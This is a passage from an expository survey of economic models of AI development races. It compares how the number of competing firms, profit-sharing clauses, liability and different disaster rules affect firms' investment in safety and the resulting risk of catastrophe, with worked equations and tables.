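With public information, extra teams always raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two. With $n$ teams, that gap averages $\mu/(n+1)$, so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. If AI companies can judge one another by the models they release, this is probably the closest of the three versions to reality, though companies can't see their rivals' unreleased systems.

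In the private-information column, five teams are safer than two, with a disaster risk of 4.0 percent compared with 4.7 percent. Armstrong and colleagues report this exception and explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to have low capability. With $\mu = 4$, the chance that the winner's capability is below 1.5 is 14 percent with two teams and less than 1 percent with five.

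With more rivals, each team also becomes less careful. A team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose full safety when it has one rival, and 3 when it has four. As a result, the winner is more likely to cut corners with five teams (24 percent of the time) than with two (14 percent), but it cuts fewer of them because its capability is usually close to the threshold. When the winner does cut corners, the average risk is 17 percent with five teams and 33 percent with two, which is enough to make the overall risk slightly lower with five.

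The risk of disaster is lowest with three or four teams, and with seven it is well above the level for two. Armstrong and colleagues plot only two teams and five, so their graph doesn't show the risk falling and then rising.

How much the exception matters depends on enmity. At $e = 0.5$, five teams are safer than two only if $\mu$ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is just 5 percent. At $e = 1$, $\mu$ has to exceed 7.3, where the risk is 2.5 percent. But at $e = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1.24, where the risk is still 26 percent. So a few more competitors could reduce a serious risk when teams are fairly friendly and keep their progress secret.

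Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They write that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. In their model, a merger simply removes one team, since the merged team's capability comes from the same range as everyone else's. A real merger might produce a stronger team. With public information, a merger that included the leader would then make the race safer by increasing its lead. A merger of two trailing teams could make the race more dangerous if it brought them level with the leader.

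### Making the winner share its gains

Enmity in this model is the gap between winning and losing, so narrowing that gap should make teams more careful. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study one way to narrow it, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes.

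Bova and colleagues add two numbers to the race model. The pledge $\tau$ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity $e_{wc}$ measures how little a firm cares for the causes that receive it. At 0 a firm values a donation as much as its own profit, and at 1 it considers the donation as worthless as a disaster. A safe win is then worth $1-\tau e_{wc}$, and winning beats losing by only $(1-\tau)e$. Dividing the second by the first gives the enmity that governs the firms' behavior:

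$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

With $e = 0.5$ and $e_{wc} = 0.4$, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.31 if firms pledge half the prize. If they pledge all of it, enmity falls to zero and no firm has a reason to skimp on safety. The table applies the formulas to the public-information race with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$. Its last column shows the highest donation enmity at which firms would still gain by pledging the whole prize.

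| Firms | Risk without a clause | Risk with half pledged ($e_{wc} = 0.4$) | Donation enmity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9% | 14.8% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 21.1% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 31.8% | 0.67 |

Sharing lowers the risk for any number of firms, but entry still raises it. Five firms that pledge half are more dangerous than two that pledge nothing, and they would have to pledge about 70 percent to match the two firms' risk.

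Firms also have more reason to join as their number grows. With three firms, the limit in the last column is already above the enmity of 0.5. Such firms would pledge everything, even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the causes in question, because a race without a clause is so likely to leave everyone with nothing.

A clause can also attract a firm that knows it is ahead. Suppose the leader would choose a safety of 0.4 without a clause. With a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 71 percent is enough for full safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71. A leader gains nothing only if it is so far ahead that it would have chosen full safety without the clause.

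The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a firm from keeping its own profits while the others are bound by their pledges, but it also means that one newcomer can cancel the arrangement for everyone by refusing to sign. More entrants make the clause more valuable and, in practice, probably harder to agree on. Bova and colleagues also warn that a firm with a huge windfall might become powerful enough to escape its promise. In their model, firms have good reasons to want an enforceable clause, but the model doesn't show that anyone could enforce one.

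### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

Each team in the 2013 model brings its own capability, so an extra team adds to the field's total capability. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms share a fixed pool of resources, so an extra firm only leaves less for the others. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities. Safety delays the firm's AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to "doom", the economists' term for an existential catastrophe.

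In this model, fragmentation raises the conditional doom risk, which is the chance that AGI leads to doom once somebody has built it. The economists also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though its expected value to them is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the conditional doom risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

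A small model with the same ingredients shows how these results can arise. (The equations are an illustration, not the ones in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) Each of $n$ firms has resources $r$, and firm $i$ puts a share $a_i$ of them into speed. Its chance per year of reaching AGI is $ra_i$, and if it gets there first, doom follows with probability $a_i$. Safe AGI brings the winner 1 and the others nothing, and doom costs every firm $\ell$. If firms discount the future at a rate $\rho$, firm $i$'s expected payoff is

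$$U_i = \frac{ra_i(1-a_i) - \ell\sum_j ra_j^2}{\rho+\sum_j ra_j}$$

When all firms choose the same share $a$, no firm gains by changing its own if

$$\rho\left[1-2(1+\ell)a\right] + ra\left[(n-1)(1-a)-n(1+\ell)a\right] = 0$$

The first bracket reflects a firm's wish to have AGI sooner, and the second its wish to win. For one particular number of firms, the same $a$ makes both brackets zero, so resources have no effect on it. That number is

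$$n^* = 2+\frac{1}{\ell}$$

A firm's expected payoff is also zero at this number. The table uses a loss ratio of 0.5, a discount rate of 5 percent and a total pool $nr$ of 0.6. At that loss ratio, the critical number is four.

| Firms | Conditional doom risk | Expected years to AGI | Payoff per firm | Doom risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10.0 | 0.50 | 13.0% |
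| 2 | 27.6% | 6.0 | 0.17 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 5.0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 36.0% | 4.6 | −0.08 | 36.4% |

When eight firms rather than one hold the same 0.6 of resources, they produce AGI more than twice as fast, and it is more than twice as likely to be fatal. Most of the increase in risk comes from adding the second firm. These figures depend on arbitrary inputs and do not estimate the real risk. Gan regards competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and uses a calibrated simulation to estimate the size of its effect.

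The last column shows the sign change. When firms expect to gain from AGI, they lose by waiting for it, so firms with few resources cut safety to shorten the wait. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, which lets firms be more careful. When firms expect to lose from AGI, they benefit from delay, and the hope of delaying it restrains them a little. That hope restrains them less when extra resources bring AGI close whatever any one firm does.

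In the eight-firm case, each firm expects to lose from the race, with a payoff of −0.08, but it would lose more by stopping alone. If the other seven carried on as before, its payoff would fall to −0.14, because it would give up its chance of winning and remain exposed to the others' mistakes. All eight would prefer that nobody raced. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would also explain why some executives call for regulation while they invest billions, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them at once.

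*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when to deploy AGI and finds that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines the timing. That reasoning applies when the danger is the same whoever deploys first, but when a firm can make its own system safer, the size of the loss still affects how careful it is. In the illustration, raising the loss ratio from 0.5 to 1 lowers the doom risk with eight firms from 36.0 to 28.9 percent, although all eight still race.

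### Mergers, commitments and a cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capability. In the illustration, merging eight firms into two lowers the conditional doom risk from 36.0 to 27.6 percent, while closing six firms and leaving the other two with their original resources lowers it only to 30.2 percent.

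However, conditional doom risk does not reflect when AGI arrives. The two merged firms would take 6 years on average to build it, and the two small firms left after the closures would take 22. The chance of doom within ten years is 32 percent with the original eight firms, 22 percent after the merger and 11 percent after the closures. If outside researchers could use the extra years to make AGI safer, the closures would look even better. Whether a regulator should want the remaining firms to be rich therefore depends on the value of extra time before AGI.

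Another finding is that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may benefit. In the illustration, if one of two firms commits to putting 25 percent of its resources into speed instead of 27.6 percent, the other does best to reduce its own share to 27.1 percent, and both expect higher payoffs. These changes are small, and they require the rival to believe the promise. Fudenberg and Koh note that the 2013 race is static, so it doesn't address whether firms can observe one another and coordinate over time. They describe the 2026 model as the same static game with market structure added.

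Entry can help even in this model if the newcomer is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. To see the first effect, suppose a public project joins the two firms in the illustration, with the same resources as each firm, and puts only 10 percent of them into speed. The conditional doom risk falls from 27.6 to 25.9 percent because the project sometimes wins in place of a riskier firm.

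The private firms' response is less certain. In the illustration, they become slightly less careful because they have another rival to beat, and the share of resources they put into speed rises from 27.6 to 28.7 percent. A public project would therefore have to be clearly safer than the incumbents. If it put more than about 21 percent of its resources into speed, its entry would raise the risk, even if its own AGI were less dangerous than theirs.

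## Share contests in which firms give up safety for capability

In the 2013 race model, only the winner's carelessness causes harm. Polborn instead uses the least-safe rule, so the least restrained product endangers everyone even if another product sells better. Extra competitors can make the outcome safer under this rule if firms have enough to lose.

### A danger threshold that nobody knows

Polborn opens with the atomic bomb. Some physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to go ahead only if the odds were below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the odds so precisely. Ignition was either physically possible or it wasn't, and the physicists were unsure which. An AI developer may face similar uncertainty if some degree of autonomy is harmless,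 a slightly greater degree is fatal, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

In the model, each firm $i$ chooses a level $x_i$ between 0 and a maximum $\bar{x}$. For an AI company, $x_i$ could be how much it lets its system do without human approval. A higher $x_i$ makes the product stronger but also more likely to cross the unknown threshold. If any firm's product crosses it, the result is a catastrophe for every firm. $F(x)$ is the probability that the threshold lies at or below $x$, so the risk of catastrophe is $F(x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the highest level any firm chooses.

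If there is no catastrophe, the firms divide a prize in proportion to $x^\alpha$. A firm that gets nothing has a payoff of 0, a firm that gets the whole prize has a payoff of $\pi_i$, and a catastrophe gives every firm $-1$. Firm $i$'s expected payoff is

$$U_i = \left[1-F(x_{\max})\right]\pi_i\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}} - F(x_{\max})$$

A firm with $\pi_i = 0.1$ cares ten times as much about avoiding a catastrophe as about getting the prize. Loosening restraints costs no money, so a firm weighs only its share of the prize against the risk of catastrophe.

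### Why the most eager firm sets the level for all

Suppose one firm chooses 10 and its only rival chooses 8, with $\alpha = 1$. The danger depends only on the higher choice, 10. If the rival also moves to 10, its share rises from 44 to 50 percent and the danger stays the same, so it gains by moving. The same reasoning applies to any firm that is stricter than the loosest one. All firms therefore choose the same $x$ in every equilibrium in which they don't randomize, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others.

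Going above the common level is different because it adds to the danger. The firm with the highest $\pi$ is the first to find the extra share worth the added danger. If that firm is content to stay at 10, so are the others, and if it prefers 12, they follow. The most eager firm therefore determines how much risk the whole industry takes, and replacing a cautious rival with an even more cautious one does not change that level of risk.

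There is always one very bad equilibrium. If every other firm chooses the maximum $\bar{x}$, a firm that holds back loses market share and makes nobody safer, so it chooses $\bar{x}$ too. This is true for any number of firms from two upward. (A lone developer gets the whole prize whatever it does, so it takes no risk at all.)

Between full recklessness and the safest equilibrium, there is usually a range of caution levels that no firm would depart from alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on it. It is also the only equilibrium that remains if firms choose in turn and see one another's choices. The result about extra competitors concerns this safest equilibrium. Extra competitors may allow a more cautious level to last, but nothing in the model ensures that a larger group would reach it.

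### The condition for restraint

Suppose all $n$ firms are at the same level $x$ and the most eager one considers raising its level by 1 percent. This would raise its share of the prize by $\alpha(n-1)/n^2$ percentage points. With $\alpha = 3$, that is 0.75 points with two firms and 0.27 with ten, because a small advantage over nine rivals wins less of the prize than the same advantage over one.

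The danger rises as well. Polborn measures this with the survival elasticity $\varepsilon(x)$, which is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when $x$ rises by 1 percent:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \frac{x\,F'(x)}{1-F(x)}$$

In a catastrophe, the firm gets $-1$ in place of its expected winnings of $\pi/n$, so it loses $1+\pi/n$. It has no reason to take the small step as long as the gain in share is worth no more than the added danger. Dividing both sides by the size of the loss gives

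$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\pi\,\alpha}{1+\pi/n} \le \varepsilon(x)$$

Going from two firms to ten cuts the gain from a small step by 64 percent but, with $\pi = 0.1$, reduces a firm's loss in a catastrophe only from 1.05 to 1.01. Most of that loss is the firm's own survival, which it values the same however many rivals also die. In the 2013 race, by contrast, extra rivals leave the gain unchanged and shrink the expected loss.

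Restraint can also become impossible. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to $x$ and reaches 50 percent at $\bar{x}$. With two firms and $\pi = 0.1$, no level below the maximum satisfies the condition once $\alpha$ exceeds 42. Both firms then choose $\bar{x}$ and accept a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, though each considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as winning the prize is good.

### Worked figures, and the problem of large jumps

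Polborn's own example uses a risk that rises in a straight line, $F(x) = \gamma x$. In the safest equilibrium the condition above then holds with equality, which gives

$$\text{risk} = \left[1 + \frac{n^2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/n}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

The risk does not depend on the steepness $\gamma$, because firms allow half as much autonomy when each degree of it is twice as dangerous.

With $\pi = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 3$, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent with two firms, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. With $\alpha = 30$, where a small lead over a single rival wins nearly the whole market, the risks are 42, 32 and 21 percent.

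However, the formula checks only whether a firm would gain from a small change in $x$, and a firm can also make a large one. Suppose ten firms are at the 2.6 percent level with $\alpha = 3$. If one of them doubles its $x$, its share rises from 10 to 47 percent and the risk rises from 2.6 to 5.2 percent. Even a firm with $\pi = 0.1$ would gain from this, so the 2.6 percent level is not an equilibrium. Polborn also gives the complete condition, which compares the common level with every higher one. Applying it to the same example raises most of the figures.

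| Firms | $\alpha = 3$, small steps only | $\alpha = 3$, any step | $\alpha = 30$, small steps only | $\alpha = 30$, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Risk is still highest with two firms, but entry reduces it less than the formula suggests, especially when a small lead wins a much larger share of the market. With 100 firms and $\alpha = 3$, the corrected risk is 1.3 percent, while the formula gives 0.3 percent. The correction disappears when $\alpha$ is 1 or less, because each increase in $x$ then adds less market share than the one before.

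With other shapes of $F$, jumps can reverse the result. Polborn states the result for every shape, but the proof relies on the small-step condition. Suppose $\pi = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, and nearly all the danger lies just above a safe level, so that going slightly past that level brings a 15 percent risk and going to three times the level adds almost no more.

With two firms, staying at the safe level gives each a payoff of 0.25. A firm that tripled its $x$ would get 90 percent of the market, but its payoff after allowing for the danger would be 0.23, so both stay at the safe level. With three firms, staying gives each a payoff of 0.17, while tripling $x$ brings 82 percent of the market and a payoff of 0.20, so the firms no longer stay at the safe level. Adding the third firm therefore raises the risk of disaster from almost zero to 15 percent. With twenty firms, they all stay at the safe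 level again.

This exception holds only if a firm incurs almost all of the danger as soon as it leaves the safe zone. That is plausible for AI. For example, if the dangerous step is letting a system improve itself without supervision, a firm that has taken that step may see little reason to stop there.

The comparison also assumes that entry doesn't change which firm is the most eager. With $\alpha = 3$ and a straight-line risk, two firms that both have $\pi = 0.1$ create a risk of 6.7 percent. A third such firm lowers the risk to 6.1 percent. But a third firm with $\pi = 0.5$ would set the level for everyone and raise the risk to 22 percent. It seems more likely that one firm will be unusually eager as more firms enter.

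### How much a firm has to lose

Polborn's result requires $\pi \leq 1$, which means that even the most eager firm fears a catastrophe at least as much as it wants the prize. A firm with $\pi = 1$ would be indifferent between getting nothing for certain and taking a coin toss that yields either the whole prize or a catastrophe. Polborn considers the assumption mild, since almost anybody would refuse to play Russian roulette on those terms, whatever the prize.

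A firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, beyond its expected winnings, and the prize is worth $\pi$, so the loss ratio is $\ell = 1/\pi$ and the assumption means that $\ell \ge 1$. The table shows what happens to the safest equilibrium when the assumption fails, for a linear risk and $\alpha = 1$, where jumps cause no trouble.

| Value of the prize ($\pi$) | Loss ratio ($\ell$) | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
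|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 29.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| Only profit at stake | 0 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 47.4% |

In the bottom row, firms lose only the profit they would have made if a catastrophe occurs. This loss is proportional to a firm's share, so it shrinks by four fifths when the number of firms goes from two to ten, while the gain from giving up a little safety for capability shrinks by less than two thirds. Each entrant therefore makes the others more reckless, just as a polluter bears a smaller part of the harm when more neighbours share it.

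Between these extremes, risk rises with the number of firms until there are about $1+\sqrt{1+\pi}$ of them, and then falls. For $\pi = 10$, the peak is at about four firms. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, an additional firm could raise or lower risk depending on whether the most eager developer has a $\pi$ of 1 or 10.

The realistic loss ratio depends on the disaster. For one that kills everyone, including executives and shareholders, a ratio well above 1 seems right, at least if those people believe in the danger. For lesser disasters it may be close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a standard market failure in which many of the potential harms fall on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to prevent them. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm pays for only part of the harm it causes, through liability.

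*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing developers without the additional loss. A disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them, so $\ell = 0$. The more advanced firm determines the danger, much as the least cautious firm does in Polborn's model. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to society.

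Liability law could raise the loss ratio, but probably not by much. To raise $\ell$ above 1 through fines alone, a court would have to fine the firm more than the entire prize is worth, on top of the firm's lost winnings. A start-up with no other business would go bankrupt. A large company with profitable older products has more to lose. If those products are worth twice the contested market and a disaster would destroy them, its loss ratio is 2 even without fines. But Polborn's condition depends on the firm with the lowest loss ratio, which may well be the start-up.

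Making firms pay for all the harm may not be the right goal. Choi and colleagues find that a single developer's incentives match society's when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to its liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. A higher liability would make it wait too long before deploying a useful system. So a regulator who sets liability to get one firm's timing right may leave the loss ratio too low for entry to reduce recklessness.

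### The same contest under different disaster rules

Polborn's model and the 2013 race differ in more than the disaster rule. The calculation below isolates the rule's effect by using a single share formula and changing only the rule. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the published models.

Let $n$ identical, risk-neutral firms compete for a prize worth 1, with shares or chances of winning proportional to $x^\alpha$. Firm $i$'s system carries a hazard of $\gamma x_i$. A disaster costs each firm its winnings and a further $\ell$. When all the firms are at the same $x$ and one of them raises its own level slightly, its share grows at the rate

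$$\frac{\alpha(n-1)}{n^2x}$$

This gain is the same under every rule. What varies is the expected cost of the extra danger.

**Least safe.** The total hazard is $H = \gamma x_{\max}$, so the firm that moves up adds $\gamma$ to it for each unit of $x$. If disaster strikes, the firm loses its expected winnings of $1/n$ and the further $\ell$. Setting the gain equal to this cost gives

$$\frac{\alpha(n-1)}{n^2x} = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{n}+\ell\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \gamma x = \frac{\alpha(n-1)}{n+\ell n^2}$$

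As in Polborn's model, this is the safest of several equilibria.

**Each separately.** Now $H = \gamma\sum_j x_j$. A firm that raises its level still adds $\gamma$ per unit to the total and still stands to lose $1/n+\ell$. It therefore chooses exactly the same $x$ as under the least-safe rule. But there are now $n$ separate hazards to add up:

$$H = n\gamma x = \frac{\alpha(n-1)}{1+\ell n}$$

**Winner only.** Here the contest is a lottery for the whole prize, and a firm's system can do harm only if the firm wins, which happens one time in $n$. In that case the firm has the entire prize to lose, as well as $\ell$. The condition becomes

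$$\frac{\alpha(n-1)}{n^2x} = \frac{\gamma(1+\ell)}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \gamma x = \frac{\alpha(1-1/n)}{1+\ell}$$

The table turns these hazards into probabilities of disaster, $1-e^{-H}$, for $\alpha = 1$.

| Disaster rule | Loss ratio ($\ell$) | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0 | 39.3% | 55.1% | 59.3% |
| Least safe | 0 | 39.3% | 55.1% | 59.3% |
| Each separately | 0 | 63.2% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
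| Winner only | 10 | 4.4% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Least safe | 10 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Each separately | 10 | 4.7% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

At a loss ratio of 0, the risk of disaster rises with the number of firms under every rule. At a loss ratio of 10, the risk is far lower throughout, but it falls with entry only under the least-safe rule. For the other two rules, the formulas show that entry doesn't reduce the risk at any loss ratio, and a high ratio only limits the increase. With $\ell = 10$, the risk can't exceed 8.7 percent under the winner-only rule or 9.5 percent under the separate-hazard rule, however many firms enter.

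Under the separate-hazard rule, competition can raise the risk of disaster even though each firm becomes more careful as others enter. With $\ell = 10$, the hazard per system falls from 0.024 with two firms to 0.009 with ten, just as it does under the least-safe rule. But with ten firms, five times as many systems are in use, so the total risk rises.

Real AI systems probably lie between the cases of a common threshold and fully separate failures. If a fraction $c$ of each system's hazard comes from a threshold they all share and the rest is separate, firms choose the same $x$ as before, and the total hazard is $\gamma x\,[c+(1-c)n]$. At $\ell = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, the risk rises from 3.5 percent with two firms to 4.8 percent with ten. At $c = 0.9$, the same increase in firms lowers the risk from 2.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a third firm to two lowers the risk only if about 88 percent or more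 of the hazard is common to all systems.

The common part may be large. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that developers increasingly build on similar methods, so most systems may inherit the same flaws. But they also find that similarity makes premature deployment more likely. A firm gains from deploying early only if its system is safe, and it gains most by taking customers from a rival whose system is also safe. Similar systems are more often safe together, which raises the reward for deploying first. Similarity may therefore reduce the number of separate ways to fail while giving each firm more reason to hurry.

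Whether firms race at all can depend on whose system can cause a disaster. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, treats the race as a choice between pausing and going ahead. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, disaster must be certain for both sides to prefer pausing regardless of what the other does. If a loser's misaligned system can cause one too, pausing can become the only equilibrium over a range of high probabilities, because a firm that pauses removes a danger its system would have posed even if it had lost.

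### Dividing the prize or awarding it by lottery

Under the least-safe and separate-hazard rules, the chance of disaster doesn't depend on who wins. The equivalence between share and lottery contests therefore extends to disaster risk, and risk-neutral firms choose the same $x$ in both. Dividing the market among developers instead of giving it all to one winner would not by itself make risk-neutral firms more careful.

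The equivalence fails under the winner-only rule. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a lottery contest in which the danger can come from every firm's system or only from the winner's. In the winner-only version, a firm that gives up safety and wins puts its own full prize at risk.

Suppose the firms share the revenue, but only one system, picked with the same odds as in the lottery, ends up running something critical and can cause a disaster. A reckless firm then risks only its own share of the revenue, and its rivals bear the rest of the loss. With two firms, $\alpha = 1$ and $\ell = 0$, the risk of disaster is 63 percent when they share the revenue and 39 percent when one firm takes it all. At $\ell = 10$ the risks are nearly equal, at 4.7 percent and 4.4 percent, because the firms mostly fear the further loss, which is the same in both contests.

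### What separates Polborn's result from the 2013 race

Even with the share formula, more firms always raise the risk under the winner-only rule, as they usually do in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under the least-safe rule, more firms lower the risk if the loss ratio is at least 1.

The reverse experiment is to keep the 2013 race and change its disaster rule. Take the version in which no team knows any team's capability. A team that cuts its safety by a small $\varepsilon$ still gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$, where $e$ is enmity, $s$ is the common safety level and $\mu$ is the range of capabilities. But the cut now endangers everyone for certain, so it costs $\varepsilon$ times the team's whole expected value in a safe world, $1-e+e/n$. Balancing the two gives

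$$s = \mu\left(\ell+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 0.5$, which makes the loss ratio 1, the risk is 25 percent with two teams, 40 percent with five and 45 percent with ten. Under the original rule it is 50, 80 and 90 percent. With $\mu = 2$ and the same enmity, the new rule removes all risk for any number of teams, while the original rule gives 60 percent with ten.

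The disaster rule and the loss ratio thus account for most of the disagreement between the two models. The rest comes from the race's scoring, because extra rivals reduce the gain from cutting corners in a share contest but not in the race. Extra teams can therefore still add some risk in the modified race.

The loss ratio also means something slightly different in the race. There, a losing team still stands to lose its satisfaction that a rival succeeded safely, whereas in Polborn's model the loser stands to lose its own survival. A company may well be indifferent to a rival's success and still very much want to survive, which is a reason to assume a higher loss ratio than the word "enmity" might suggest.

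Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues later found that fragmentation raises the risk. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result either, because the firms in their model race to be first and draw on a fixed pool of resources for safety.

### When safety costs money

Polborn suggests that most of the 2025 results would still hold if a higher $x$ also required investment. Firms that value the prize much less than the leader might then choose a lower $x$, and a very high $\alpha$ would no longer guarantee full recklessness if the investment were expensive enough. Restraint would still require no investment.

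In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves its chance of winning but may also make a given level of safety harder to reach. When every system can cause a disaster, a firm's safety spending protects its expected winnings and whatever else it would lose. If it would lose nothing else, the amount at stake is half the prize with two equal firms and a tenth with ten, so an extra rival gives each firm less reason to spend on safety. If its other losses would be ten times the prize (a loss ratio of 10), the amount at stake falls only from 10.5 times the prize to 10.1.

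Jensen and colleagues solve their model by computer for two firms, with no entry, and vary the price of computing power. For identical firms, a higher price makes the outcome safer only if safety falls when a firm increases all its spending in proportion. This happens when progress in performance creates new dangers faster than safety research removes them. Otherwise a higher price makes the outcome less safe, because firms buy less safety along with less performance. The result holds whether every system can cause a disaster or only the winner's. The same condition matters for entry into a share contest, which usually leaves each firm with a smaller budget, because smaller developers are safer only if the condition holds.

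Helping one firm has less regular effects. A small subsidy to one of two equal firms can raise the risk, while a large enough one brings it close to zero, because the favoured firm gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about its rival and spend its cheap computing power on safety.

If the firms differ in productivity and performance makes safety much harder, a subsidy usually does more good when it goes to the stronger firm. Subsidizing the weaker firm narrows the gap between them, which leads both to give up safety for performance. A subsidy typically helps if it goes to a firm that is much more worried about safety than its rival, but it often makes a disaster more likely if that firm is only somewhat more worried.

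## Models with time, compute and a shared hazard

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, firms buy all their computing power at once. Real development takes time, so a lab that slows down can learn more about safety before it builds its most dangerous systems, and its rivals can watch what it does and respond. Gan studies this learning in a calibrated simulation, and Fudenberg and Koh study the rivals' responses in a theory of when firms stop.

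In a calibrated simulation, the modeler sets the parameters of the equations to match a few targets. The simulation can show how large an effect would be in a given scenario, but not whether the scenario is right. Gan takes the main targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, and describes them as judgments, not estimates.

### The value of a month

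Gan's scenario is a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab spends 50 percent of its compute on making its models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. At this pace, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

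A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, so a lab that slows down reaches the dangerous levels better prepared, but it also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed, $V$ is 8.3 percent, so a month's delay lowers the total hazard from 1.39 to about 1.30.

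A lab has to cut its research deeply to gain much time. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.

### Deriving the hurdle

Each of $N$ labs picks a research share $x$ and keeps it for the whole takeoff. Lab $n$ finishes at time $T(x_n)$ and wins the prize for commercial leadership, $\Pi$, with probability $p_n$. Its separate business value is $B$. With a discount rate of $r$ a month, its expected payoff is

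$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\; e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. If every lab chose $x$, the whole industry would create a hazard of $H(x)$, and each lab would contribute $1/N$ of it.

Suppose all labs have chosen the same share and one considers finishing a month earlier. It would gain $r$ from receiving its payoff sooner. Its chance of winning would also rise by $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. This higher chance of winning is worth a fraction $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ of the lab's total expected payoff, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the total value at stake.

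The cost is the added hazard. The month would cost $V$ if every lab sped up, but a single lab adds only $V/N$. Setting the cost equal to the two gains and multiplying by $N$ gives the hurdle:

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much hazard. If a common rule delayed all labs together, the threshold would be just $r$, because no lab would gain on another and the rule would account for all the hazard.

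With three labs, $r = 0.25$ percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard that each lab imposes on the others and ignores, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

The contest term is large mostly because of how the model was calibrated. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research, and the contest term accounts for whatever impatience and ignored hazard don't. The calculation does show that those two are far too weak to explain such a fast race if a month's delay is really worth 8.3 percent.

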